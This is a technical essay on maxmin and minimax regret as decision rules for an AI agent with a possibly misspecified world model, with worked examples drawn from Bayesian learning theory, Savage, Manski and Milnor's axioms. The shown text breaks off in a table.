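# Maxmin and minimax regret as decision rules for an AI whose world model may be wrong

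## What goes wrong when an AI's world model is wrong?

Maxmin and minimax regret are rules for choosing under uncertainty. Maxmin picks the act with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best achievable outcome is smallest. Neither rule needs a probability for each case, so both are candidates for an AI agent that chooses using a world model that may be wrong. The usual method, which these rules would need to improve on, is to assign probabilities to all the possibilities and maximise expected utility. That works well when one of the agent's models is true, but when none is, the agent can settle on a serious mistake and keep making it however much data it receives.

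### Choosing with a model

An act is an available choice, and a policy is a plan for which act to take after each possible history. A model, or hypothesis, is a candidate description of how the world responds to the agent's acts. It assigns a probability to every outcome of every act. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an act under a model is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent with several models also needs a prior, which is a probability for each model before any data arrive. The agent uses the prior to average each act's expected utility over the models, then takes the act with the highest average.

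The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its weights on the models as data arrive. It multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to what just happened, then rescales the products so they add up to one. The results are the new weights, called the posterior. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) set out the classical case for this procedure, which is that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, including transitivity, must hold beliefs that obey the laws of probability and must maximise expected utility. But Hansen and Sargent point out in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that an agent that ranks acts this way places full confidence in both its prior and its models.

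Much of the theory of Bayesian learning assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's models. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that if the prior gives the true model any probability above zero (a "grain of truth"), the agent's predictions converge on what actually happens as long as it sticks to one policy. Misspecification means that none of the models is the true one. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that a poor prior has less influence as data accumulate, but more data generally does not help with a misspecified model.

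### A worked failure

For example, an agent might choose each round between two slot-machine arms. The safe arm always pays 0.7. The risky arm pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent has two models, in which the risky arm succeeds with probability 0.3 and 0.8 respectively. The true probability is 0.6, so the safe arm is better. The agent sees the risky arm's outcome every round, whichever arm it plays, so it never lacks data.

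With even odds on the two models, the agent values the risky arm at 0.55 and correctly starts on the safe arm. Each success then multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.3 by about 2.67, and each failure multiplies them by about 0.29. Successes come six times in ten, so the logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.087 a round on average. After 100 rounds with 60 successes, the odds are roughly 6,200 to 1 in favour of 0.8. The agent prefers the risky arm once the odds exceed 4 to 1, because its estimated value is then above the safe arm's 0.7. The agent may return to the safe arm for a while after a run of failures, but the odds climb without limit, and eventually it plays only the worse arm. It then loses 0.1 a round on average compared with the safe arm, or 100 units in a thousand rounds.

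The general result behind this concerns relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how badly a model fits a true distribution. To compute it, take the logarithm of the true probability of each outcome divided by the model's probability, and average over outcomes as they truly occur:

- For the model 0.8: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.
- For the model 0.3: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192.

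The difference is the 0.087 above. Sosa and colleagues give the theorem for independent observations and finitely many models. If the prior gives every model some weight and a single model has the smallest relative entropy, that model's posterior probability goes to one, whether or not the model is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to far richer families of models.

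Of the two models, 0.8 is the better forecast. But relative entropy doesn't depend on payoffs, and the agent's decision depends only on whether the success rate is above or below 0.7. The posterior goes to 0.8 whenever the true rate exceeds about 0.561. If the true rate were 0.55, the posterior would go to 0.3, which is also false, but the agent would choose correctly. It would also choose correctly at 0.75. It chooses wrongly only when the true rate is between 0.561 and 0.7, because the best-fitting model then ranks the two acts in the wrong order. A false model is therefore not always harmful, but the agent can't tell from the posterior whether its own model is.

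In a thousand rounds the model 0.8 predicts about 800 successes, give or take 13 or so, and the agent will see about 600. A routine check of fit would reject both models, but Bayes' rule includes no such check because it only compares the models with one another. The most common statistical repair, a family of methods described by Jewson, doesn't help much here either. These methods raise the probability of the data to a power below one, so that the posterior changes more slowly. A power of one half would halve the drift in the log odds to about 0.044 a round, but the posterior would still settle on the same model. Adding the right model would help a great deal. If the agent had given 0.6 a prior probability of one in a million, that model would become as probable as 0.8 after about 125 rounds, which is also when the safe arm regains the lead.

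The agent in this example can observe the arm without having to act. Often an agent learns only from the results of its own actions, and then its beliefs and actions can keep each other from changing. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for such agents in which the agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief is the best fit, among its models, to the data its actions produce. They prove that if a misspecified learner's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

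In one example, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises, and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are actually independent, so the feedback does nothing. All the instructor's models leave out regression to the mean and treat the second performance as the first plus some effect of the feedback. Because misstating the quality of a performance lowers the instructor's payoff, the instructor mostly criticises bad performances and praises good ones. Better performances tend to follow the bad ones, so in the best-fitting model criticism helps. Worse performances tend to follow the good ones, so praise appears to do harm. The instructor now has a reason to criticise mildly good performances too, which changes the data and shifts the estimates again.

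### Why the true model is usually missing

Even a very large class of models can leave out the process an AI has to predict. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no physical computer could run, puts a prior over every environment that a program can approximate from below. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in that class. If the agent has to treat its own actions as part of the history it predicts, that history therefore comes from outside the class. They prove that a version of AIXI that does this can fail to learn an environment that only repeats each action back.

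The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the paper leaves open whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. The paper also shows that a rescaled version of the same predictor learns every deterministic environment. The proof is therefore only modest evidence that being part of the world prevents an agent from learning. The evidence is clearer when there are two agents. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the first one's model class, so the Bayesian guarantees no longer apply.

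An agent that does fit inside a computer is too small to model everything in its world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, who with Alexander Appel began infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents built for misspecification, explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself, and no hypothesis can include a full model of the agent. Nor can the agent fully model anything able to predict it. If it could, it could work out what the predictor expected it to do next and do the opposite. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday examples of human drivers who anticipate how a self-driving car behaves and users who adapt to a recommendation system. In both, the world responds to the agent's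 policy as well as to its individual acts.

When an agent's world model is wrong, its beliefs may never settle. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of an observer who believes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias. If heads and tails alternate, the observer's forecast approaches one half, which is wrong but still usable. But suppose each run is twice as long as the last (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on). At the end of each run, the observer gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, which will not appear at all in the next run. Each time, the error takes longer to correct.

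One serious reply to this pessimism, from a commenter on that essay, is that an agent can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are intractable to compute in general. But if the learner submits a network in which every node is connected to every other, the first function returns the number of nodes and the second returns one, so a single query identifies the function. The response in the comments was that such cases are contrived, and that it seems extremely implausible that people could write down a class of models that an agent can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the real universe. That response is convincing for the physical world, but less so for narrow tasks.

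The other reply concerns agents that model one another. Game theorists use the term "grain of truth problem" for the problem of finding a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain over that class. After years of impossibility results, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that such a class exists. Their class contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. It relies on a "reflective oracle", which programs can query about the behaviour of programs, including those that query the oracle. An algorithm can approximate the oracle as closely as one likes, but with no way to tell how close the approximation is.

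So realizability does not have to fail just because agents predict one another. Kosoy objected on AXRP that the agents must agree beforehand on the oracle and on the type of prior, and Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still consider the search for a general and natural class open. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but say its serious limitation is that it requires unbounded computation, so it gives little help to an agent with limited computation in a world bigger than itself.

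### Beliefs without a single prior

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that uncertainty differs in kind from risk, where the odds are known. Under Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. The usual way to represent this is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions representing the agent's beliefs. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. For one pull of the risky arm, an agent unsure whether the probability is 0.3 or 0.8 would therefore hold every value from 0.3 to 0.8, including the true 0.6.

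Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't just put a prior over the distributions in a credal set and average them. Kosoy answered with the example of an infinite string of bits. An agent may be confident that every even-numbered bit is zero but have no idea about the rest, which something uncomputable might be generating. The set of all distributions that make the even bits zero represents what the agent knows. Averaging over that set gives a single distribution, which makes definite forecasts about the odd bits even though the agent has no idea about them. A credal set lets an agent be right about part of the world without describing all of it. However, the agent still needs some correct assumption about the world. In the learning problem that Kosoy and Pathak study, each hypothesis is a map from arms to credal sets, and the guarantees require that the true behaviour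 of the world satisfy one of those hypotheses.

Hansen and Sargent distinguish ambiguity, which is not knowing what weights to give the models, from misspecification, which is not knowing how a model's own probabilities are flawed. For example, an agent may wonder whether the arm's rate is nearer 0.3 or 0.8. It may also suspect that the rate is really 0.1, or that the machine's owner lowers it whenever the agent starts to play. The interval from 0.3 to 0.8 accounts for the ambiguity in the first case but not for the misspecification in the other two.

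Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, study decision makers who posit a set of models on scientific or other substantive grounds but are "afraid that none of them is correct". They show that someone who considers only the worst case within the set is neutral towards misspecification in this strict sense. They propose also considering models outside the set, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. A blunter remedy is to widen the set itself, but a set that includes every success rate from 0 to 1 rules nothing out, so it gives the agent no information about the arm.

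A credal set of any width describes belief, but the agent still has to act. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bet in which a powerful predictor called Omega asks one of two yes-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes. The player gains $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice of question is unrelated to the coming answer expects to make 5 cents and accepts. But Omega knows both the truth and what the player will answer. If the player would get at least one question wrong, Omega asks one of those. The player is right on both only one time in four, and so loses 47.5 cents a round on average. The Bayesian could avoid this loss by adopting a model in which the question depends on an answer not yet given, but the essay calls that causal structure odd.

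Suppose instead that the player puts no probability on how Omega chooses and allows for every possibility. Betting is then worth anything from a loss of 47.5 cents, if Omega is hostile, to a gain of 57.5 cents, if Omega is as helpful as it can be. Refusing is worth exactly zero. With a single prior, the player could choose by comparing expected utilities. Here the range for betting includes values both above and below zero, so the player needs a further rule to decide whether to bet.

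## What do maxmin and minimax regret tell an agent to do?

An agent using maxmin refuses Omega's bet, because only betting could lose money. An agent using minimax regret accepts it, because refusing would give up 57.5 cents a round if Omega is helpful, which is more than the 47.5 cents that betting could lose if Omega is hostile.

### The two rules

Write u(a, m) for the expected utility of act a under model m. Maxmin looks only at each act's worst model:

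- maxmin: choose a to maximise [min over m of u(a, m)].

Minimax regret needs an extra step. The regret of an act under a model is the best utility that any act on the menu achieves under that model, minus what this act yields:

- regret(a, m) = [max over b of u(b, m)] − u(a, m);
- minimax regret: choose a to minimise [max over m of regret(a, m)].

For example, suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete old files from a company's server. The agent has two models. In the "safe" model nobody needs the files, and in the "hazard" model some of them are the only copies of important records. The agent can proceed, check first or refuse. If the files are safe to delete, checking delays the job. If there is a hazard, the agent finds it by checking and stops, having wasted a little effort.

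| Act | Utility if safe | Utility if hazard | Worst case | Regret if safe | Regret if hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Check first | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agent using maxmin refuses, because every other act could end below zero. An agent using minimax regret checks first, because checking is never more than 4 short of the best available act.

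An agent that maximises expected utility needs a probability p for the hazard. Proceeding has an expected utility of 10 − 30p, checking 6 − 7p and refusing 0. The agent proceeds if p is below 4/23 (about 17%), checks if p is between 4/23 and 6/7 (about 86%), and refuses if p is higher. Maxmin refuses, which an expected-utility maximiser would do only if it were nearly sure of the hazard.

### Wald's rule and Savage's complaint

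Maxmin entered statistics through Abraham Wald, who wanted to treat statistical problems as decisions. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the idea to a 1939 paper in which Wald proposed minimising the largest expected loss when the statistician has no prior. Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) developed this into a general theory and compared the statistician's problem to a game against Nature. Wald granted that Nature can hardly want to do harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

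The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951. Giocoli recounts that Savage called Wald's rule ultrapessimistic and wrote that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". Hurwicz's rule reduces the pessimism by also giving some weight to the best case. Savage instead had the agent measure the shortfall from the best achievable utility, rather than utility itself. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls this shortfall "loss" and avoids the word "regret" as too emotional. Both men called their rule "minimax", Wald meaning maxmin and Savage meaning minimax regret, which still causes confusion.

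Savage's main objection was that maxmin can make evidence worthless. In his example, a person is about to use a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 in either case. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maxmin, the person throws it away. If a free test gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred, following the test yields −1.09 on average when the ladder is defective, slightly worse than the −1 from always discarding it. A person using maxmin therefore discards the ladder even when it passes, and would do so at any error rate above zero. Under minimax regret, the person follows the test, because its maximum regret is 0.09, compared with 2 for always discarding the ladder.

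The file-deleting agent is in the same position as the owner of the ladder. If the hazard is real, no policy can do better than 0, and any policy that might proceed or check does worse. A maxmin agent therefore won't do the job, even if it can run a fallible test for free.

Savage also discusses an example from Hodges and Lehmann in which a forecaster watches many tosses of a coin and then states a probability of heads for the next one. The forecaster pays a fine equal to the squared error, so the fine for a forecast of f is (1 − f)² after heads and f² after tails. If the coin's true rate of heads is r, the expected fine is (f − r)² + r(1 − r). Under maxmin, the forecaster always says one half, whatever the earlier tosses showed, because only that forecast guarantees an expected fine of no more than one quarter. No forecast can reduce r(1 − r), which comes from the coin's own randomness,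 so the regret is just (f − r)². After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the minimax-regret forecast is about 0.86.

Minimax regret can have this problem too. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) reports that Parmigiani argued this in 1992. Suppose two models predict the same test results and together determine the agent's largest regret. If the test helps only under some third model, it can't lower that maximum, so the agent won't pay even a small fee for it. Savage's objection is still a good reason to prefer regret in problems like the ladder, where the test distinguishes the cases that matter.

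The two rules recommend the same act when the best achievable utility is the same under every model. If that utility is always k, regret is k minus utility, so the act whose maximum regret is smallest also has the highest worst-case utility. Savage notes that the problems Wald regarded as typical had this property, with k equal to zero. Savage therefore thought Wald had more than foreshadowed minimax regret, although Wald said in conversation that Savage had invented it.

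In the file-deleting example, the best achievable utility is 10 if the job is safe and 0 if there is a hazard. Suppose the agent received an extra 10 whenever there was a hazard, whatever it did. The worst cases would become −10 for proceeding, 6 for checking and 0 for refusing, so maxmin would check first. Neither the regrets nor the expected-utility ranking for any p would change. Maxmin's choice can therefore depend on a bonus the agent cannot influence. The rules can also agree for other reasons, such as when one act is best under every model, but Manski (2026) stresses in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that they agree only in special cases.

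### From models to credal sets

An agent often knows something about the probability of the hazard without knowing it exactly. Suppose its credal set contains every p from 0.1 to 0.3. Maxmin over a credal set scores each act by its lowest expected utility over the distributions in the set. Here the scores are the expected utilities at p = 0.3, which are 1 for proceeding, 3.9 for checking and 0 for refusing. An agent using maxmin therefore now checks first. If the evidence had limited p to at most 0.01, the agent would have proceeded, since proceeding would be worth at least 9.7. It refuses only if the set extends above 6/7. The agent's caution therefore depends heavily on how wide the credal set is. Statisticians call maxmin over a credal set Γ-maximin, and economists call it maxmin expected utility (Manski 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*).

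Regret extends to credal sets in two ways, which differ in what the agent compares itself with:

- The first treats each distribution in the set as a model. The benchmark is the act that someone who knew p would choose. At p = 0.1 that is to proceed, and at p = 0.3 it is to check. The largest regrets are 2.9 for proceeding, 1.7 for checking and 7 for refusing.
- The second averages the regrets in the table, so the benchmark is someone who knew whether the hazard was real. The largest average regrets are 6, 3.7 and 9.

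Both versions recommend checking first here, but they can recommend different acts in other cases. The first more closely fits the definition of regret given above, because it doesn't penalize the agent for failing to foresee an outcome that even the correct probabilities leave uncertain. Savage shows that an act's largest regret is the same on both versions if the set contains every possible distribution over the columns. In that case, both versions depend only on the figures in the table, and so does maxmin.

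### Randomised choice and the least favourable prior

The agent could also let a random device decide. Savage credits Wald with pointing out that this is nearly always possible, since anyone can toss a coin. The result of the toss must be unrelated to which model is true. The calculation below would not hold if a predictor such as Omega could foresee the toss.

Suppose the agent proceeds with probability q and otherwise checks. Its expected regret is 4(1 − q) if the job is safe and 20q + (1 − q), or 1 + 19q, if there is a hazard. The first falls as q rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at q = 3/23 (about 13%). The agent's largest expected regret is then 80/23, or about 3.5, compared with 4 for always checking.

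An expected-utility maximiser never gains by randomising, because the value of a mixture of actions is an average of their values and can't exceed the best of them. Under a worst-case rule, a mixture can beat every action in it, because the actions do badly under different models. Here, though, a maxmin agent still refuses, because any chance of proceeding or checking makes expected utility negative under the hazard.

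The improvement from 4 to 3.5 is also only in expectation. If the hazard is real, the agent still deletes the records about one time in eight, with a regret of 20. Someone who cares about the largest regret after the coin has landed should always check.

The figure of 80/23 is the best possible because an adversary who chooses the probability p of the hazard can force an expected regret that high, even if the agent then picks the act with the lowest expected regret. *Statistical game*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes this kind of set-up as a game in which Nature's randomised strategy is a probability measure. The expected regrets are 20p for proceeding, 4 − 3p for checking and 10(1 − p) for refusing. The lowest of the three rises along 20p until p = 4/23, falls along 4 − 3p until p = 6/7, and then falls to zero along 10(1 − p). It peaks at 80/23 when p = 4/23, which is therefore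 the least favourable prior.

So the agent can guarantee a regret of at most 80/23, and the adversary can guarantee a regret of at least 80/23. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that these two guarantees are always equal when there are finitely many acts and models and both sides can randomise. They may differ without randomisation, as the figure of 4 for always checking shows.

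Savage uses the theorem as a practical test. A mixture is optimal if there is a prior under which no act has an expected regret below the mixture's largest regret. At p = 4/23, proceeding and checking both have an expected regret of 80/23, and refusing has 190/23, so no mixture of the three can have a largest regret below 80/23.

Because of this theorem, people sometimes describe both rules as expected utility under a worst-case prior. This is true in the sense that, under any fixed prior, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility, because the benchmark term doesn't depend on the chosen act. The rules differ in which prior the adversary picks. For maxmin, the adversary picks a prior that makes the agent's best expected utility as low as possible. Any p from 6/7 to 1 does this by holding it to zero. For minimax regret, the adversary picks a prior under which the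 agent loses the most expected utility by not knowing the true state. A nearly certain hazard doesn't do this, because the agent would refuse and lose very little.

But the worst-case prior depends on the losses, so it shouldn't be read as a belief about the world. Suppose the loss from proceeding under the hazard were 200 instead of 20. For regret, the worst-case prior's probability of the hazard would fall from 4/23 (about 17%) to 4/203 (about 2%). It would be strange to believe that the records are safer because losing them would be worse. Savage complained that people said minimax regret assumes a malevolent Nature, and he thought they were confusing the decision with a game. According to Giocoli, Wald introduced prior distributions only as mathematical tools, without supposing that they exist.

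The prior also does not determine what the agent does, because at p = 4/23 the agent is indifferent between proceeding, checking and every mixture of the two. An expected-utility maximiser with that prior could proceed every time and risk a regret of 20. Only proceeding with probability 3/23 and checking otherwise limits the regret to 80/23 under both models.

The description can also fail completely if the agent can't randomise. Suppose three acts pay (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) under two models. Both rules choose the third act, because it pays at least 4 and its largest regret is 6, while each of the others can pay 0 and has a largest regret of 10. But no prior makes the third act the best choice, because one of the other two always has an expected payoff of at least 5.

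### What the rules are for

Savage did not think anyone should always follow minimax regret. One counterexample in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Betting has a regret of 1 if the engines survive, and declining has a regret of 1 if they don't. Minimizing the maximum regret therefore means tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet, though almost anyone would have judged obsolescence unlikely. Similarly, an agent with good evidence that only one deletion job in a thousand is hazardous should usually proceed, but that evidence doesn't affect the rule's result unless it narrows the credal set.

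Savage thought minimax regret is reasonable when the smallest achievable maximum regret is low compared with what other serious options risk. Someone who follows the rule can then answer a critic who has a hunch or a tip that the most they can lose is small, whatever the truth is. Savage argued that such cases are common because an observation that takes little effort can often be useful when the stakes are high. In the file-deleting example, checking first is such an observation, with a maximum regret of 4, compared with 20 for proceeding and 10 for refusing.

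Savage also suggested using the rule to settle disagreements in a group, with one column for each member's opinion. Suppose Peter and Paul must place a joint bet on which side won a vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. If they agree to back whichever side leads in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks there is only about a 0.0008 chance that the sample will mislead them, so both can accept the plan without changing their minds. Savage admitted that the method is undemocratic, because an opinion counts the same however many people hold it, and that members could gain by lying about their beliefs. The first criticism also applies to an agent with many models, since a barely credible model counts as much as a well-supported one.

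Savage later gave up on the project. The preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics, and Giocoli quotes a 1961 paper in which Savage called the minimax theory "an acknowledged failure". By then Savage believed people should use their own probabilities instead.

The economist Charles Manski has revived the case for minimax regret in situations where no prior is credible. He mainly argues that an act's largest regret measures how far from optimal it could turn out to be, so the rule picks the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best act is smallest. Maxmin has no such benchmark, because it ranks acts only by their worst possible outcomes, regardless of whether the agent could have done better.

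Manski's main application is the choice between two medical treatments. Suppose the survival rate is between 0.5 and 0.6 under treatment A and between 0.3 and 0.9 under treatment B. Under maxmin, everyone gets A, because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. If everyone must have the same treatment, they get B under minimax regret, because the largest regret is 0.3 for B and 0.4 for A. If a planner can divide the patients, minimax regret assigns B to a share equal to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%, and A to the rest, which lowers the largest regret to about 0.17. The arithmetic is the same as for a randomised choice, but the planner gets the average result because the shares are real groups of patients, whereas an agent that randomises once over whether to delete a set of files gets only one of the possible outcomes.

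Manski also compares minimax regret with standard hypothesis tests, which usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting a better one. Those limits do not depend on how much harm each error does. When a planner uses trial data to choose between two treatments, the regret of a procedure is the probability that it picks the worse treatment, multiplied by the welfare lost by doing so. Minimax regret therefore treats both kinds of error the same way, giving more weight to errors that lose more welfare.

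Another application, climate policy, is closer to the problem of a wrong world model. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to identify the best one. Researchers usually average the models' projections. In 2021, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed keeping the models separate and choosing a policy by minimax regret, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. This avoids having to decide how much to trust each model, but the rule still covers only the models on the list.

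Dominitz and Manski (2025) say in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that decision theory doesn't rank expected utility, maxmin or minimax regret as more intelligent than the others. In their view, a machine's intelligence is mostly its ability to draw up a realistic list of possible states of the world. An agent can get this wrong by leaving out states it has no grounds to exclude, or by including states that it knows enough to rule out.

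Dominitz and Manski give the example of a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. With no assumption about the rest, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Assuming that the rest resembled the respondents gives exactly 54.4%, which is far too precise. Dominitz and Manski recommend assuming a limited difference between the two groups. They doubt that machine learning is on course to choose such assumptions better than people do, because published machine-learning methods mostly fill in missing data as if it resembled the observed data. That criticism of the methods is fair, but it is weak evidence about agents that can reason about why the data is missing.

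Manski's 2019 paper recommends judging a decision procedure over all the states that the designer thinks possible, even if the procedure itself uses a smaller set of models. For example, the Bayesian agent with the slot machine has zero long-run regret if only its own two models are considered, but if the designer allows for every success rate from 0 to 1, the agent can lose almost 0.14 a round for as long as it plays.

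## Which axioms separate the two rules?

Decision theorists often compare rules by their axioms, which are general conditions on how an agent should rank acts. Maxmin and minimax regret share most of the usual axioms but differ in what can change the ranking of two acts. Under maxmin, the ranking never depends on which other acts are available, but it can depend on gains and losses that the agent can't influence. Under minimax regret, the reverse holds. An agent that wants neither kind of dependence generally has to act as if it had a single prior.

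### Milnor's table

*Games Against Nature* (John Milnor, 1951) compares four rules for an agent that has no probabilities for its models. Wald's rule is maxmin and Savage's is minimax regret. Laplace's rule gives every model the same probability and maximises expected utility. Hurwicz's rule scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs.

| Axiom | What it requires | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
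|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The labels and order of acts and models don't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | An act that pays more under every model ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds as payoffs approach a limit also holds at the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
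| Linearity | Changing the unit or zero point of the whole table changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special row adjunction | A new act that is not the sole best act under any model leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | No new act changes the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every payoff under one model changes nothing | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes |
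| Column duplication | Listing the same model twice changes nothing | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Randomising between two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |

Milnor also proved that certain sets of these axioms are satisfied by only one rule. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, outline the steps for maxmin. Symmetry and row adjunction imply that it doesn't matter which model gives which payoff. With strong domination and column duplication, only an act's highest and lowest payoffs matter. Convexity then removes the highest payoff from consideration. Suppose two acts pay (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) under three models. By symmetry they are equally good, so by convexity a coin toss between them, which pays (5, 5, 0) on average, is at least as good. But the coin toss has the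 same lowest payoff as either act and its highest payoff is lower, so a high best case can't count in an act's favour. Hurwicz's rule does count it, and ranks either act above the coin toss.

The proof for minimax regret starts by adding a constant to each column so that the best payoff is the same under every model. By column linearity, this doesn't change the ranking. The two rules then agree, as they do when the file-deleting agent receives an extra 10 under the hazard. Minimax regret is therefore maxmin applied after equalising the best payoffs. A new act can raise a column's best payoff and so change the constants, which is why minimax regret satisfies only special row adjunction.

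No rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry and strong domination can also satisfy row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication together. The file-deleting example shows why. Adding 3 to every payoff under the hazard makes checking pay (6, 2) and refusing pay (0, 3). If we then add a new act that pays (3, 0), symmetry makes it exactly as good as refusing. Checking pays more than the new act under both models, so checking must rank above refusing. The same kind of argument always favours the act with the higher average payoff, as Laplace's rule does.

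Laplace's rule is sensitive to duplicates. With one safe model and one hazard model, the averages are −5 for proceeding, 2.5 for checking and 0 for refusing, so the agent checks. If the designer lists the safe model five times, the agent proceeds. If the designer instead lists the hazard model seven times, the agent refuses. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) treats row adjunction as particularly important, column linearity as less important and column duplication as unimportant, and therefore favours Laplace. That position is consistent, but it suits only an agent whose list of models has no accidental repeats. If a developer trains five networks on the same data and a sixth on different data, the five may share an error, and Laplace's rule would count it five times.

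### A new act can change the regret ranking

Suppose the file-deleting agent has a fourth option, taking the server offline for a full audit. If the files are safe to delete, the audit loses 30. If there is a hazard, it gains 20, because it also recovers records that were already missing.

| Act | Utility if safe | Utility if hazard | Regret if safe | Regret if hazard | Largest regret | Largest regret without the audit |
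|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Check first | 6 | −1 | 4 | 21 | 21 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Audit | −30 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | – |

Adding the audit makes an agent using minimax regret refuse instead of check, even though it doesn't choose the audit. The audit is the best act under the hazard, so every other act's regret there rises by 20. Checking and refusing now both have their largest regret under the hazard, where refusing is better by 1, so the advantage of checking when the files are safe no longer affects the comparison. Any gain from the audit between 9 and 40 has this effect. With a gain below 9, the agent would still check, and with a gain above 40, it would run the audit. An audit that gained nothing under the hazard would leave every other act's regret unchanged.

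Menu dependence can also make an agent take more risk. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one cupcake, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't. In those two cases respectively, continuing pays 10,000 or −10,000, going back pays 0 in both, and opening the box to check pays 5,001 or −4,999. Under minimax regret, the robot checks, because the largest regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for each of the other options. Adding a gamble that pays 20,000 or −20,000 raises the largest regret for checking to 14,999 but leaves it at 10,000 for continuing, so the robot continues without checking.

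If the file-deleting agent can randomise, then instead of refusing, it checks with probability 40/57 (about 70%) and runs the audit with probability 17/57 (about 30%). Its expected regret is then about 14.7 under either model, compared with 20 for refusing. The agent no longer always rejects the audit, but having the audit available still affects how it uses the other acts. Without that option, the agent would proceed 13% of the time instead of never.

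Maxmin avoids this problem because each act's worst case depends only on that act. A maxmin agent therefore refuses whether or not the audit is available.

### A fixed loss can change the maxmin ranking

Adding a bonus under the hazard was enough to make a maxmin agent check instead of refusing. A loss that has already happened can do the same. Suppose the company has been paying to store the files. If nobody needs them, it has wasted 20, and nothing the agent does can recover the money. This takes 20 off every payoff in the "safe" column:

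| Act | Utility if safe | Utility if hazard | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −10 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Check first | −14 | −1 | −14 | 4 |
| Refuse | −20 | 0 | −20 | 10 |

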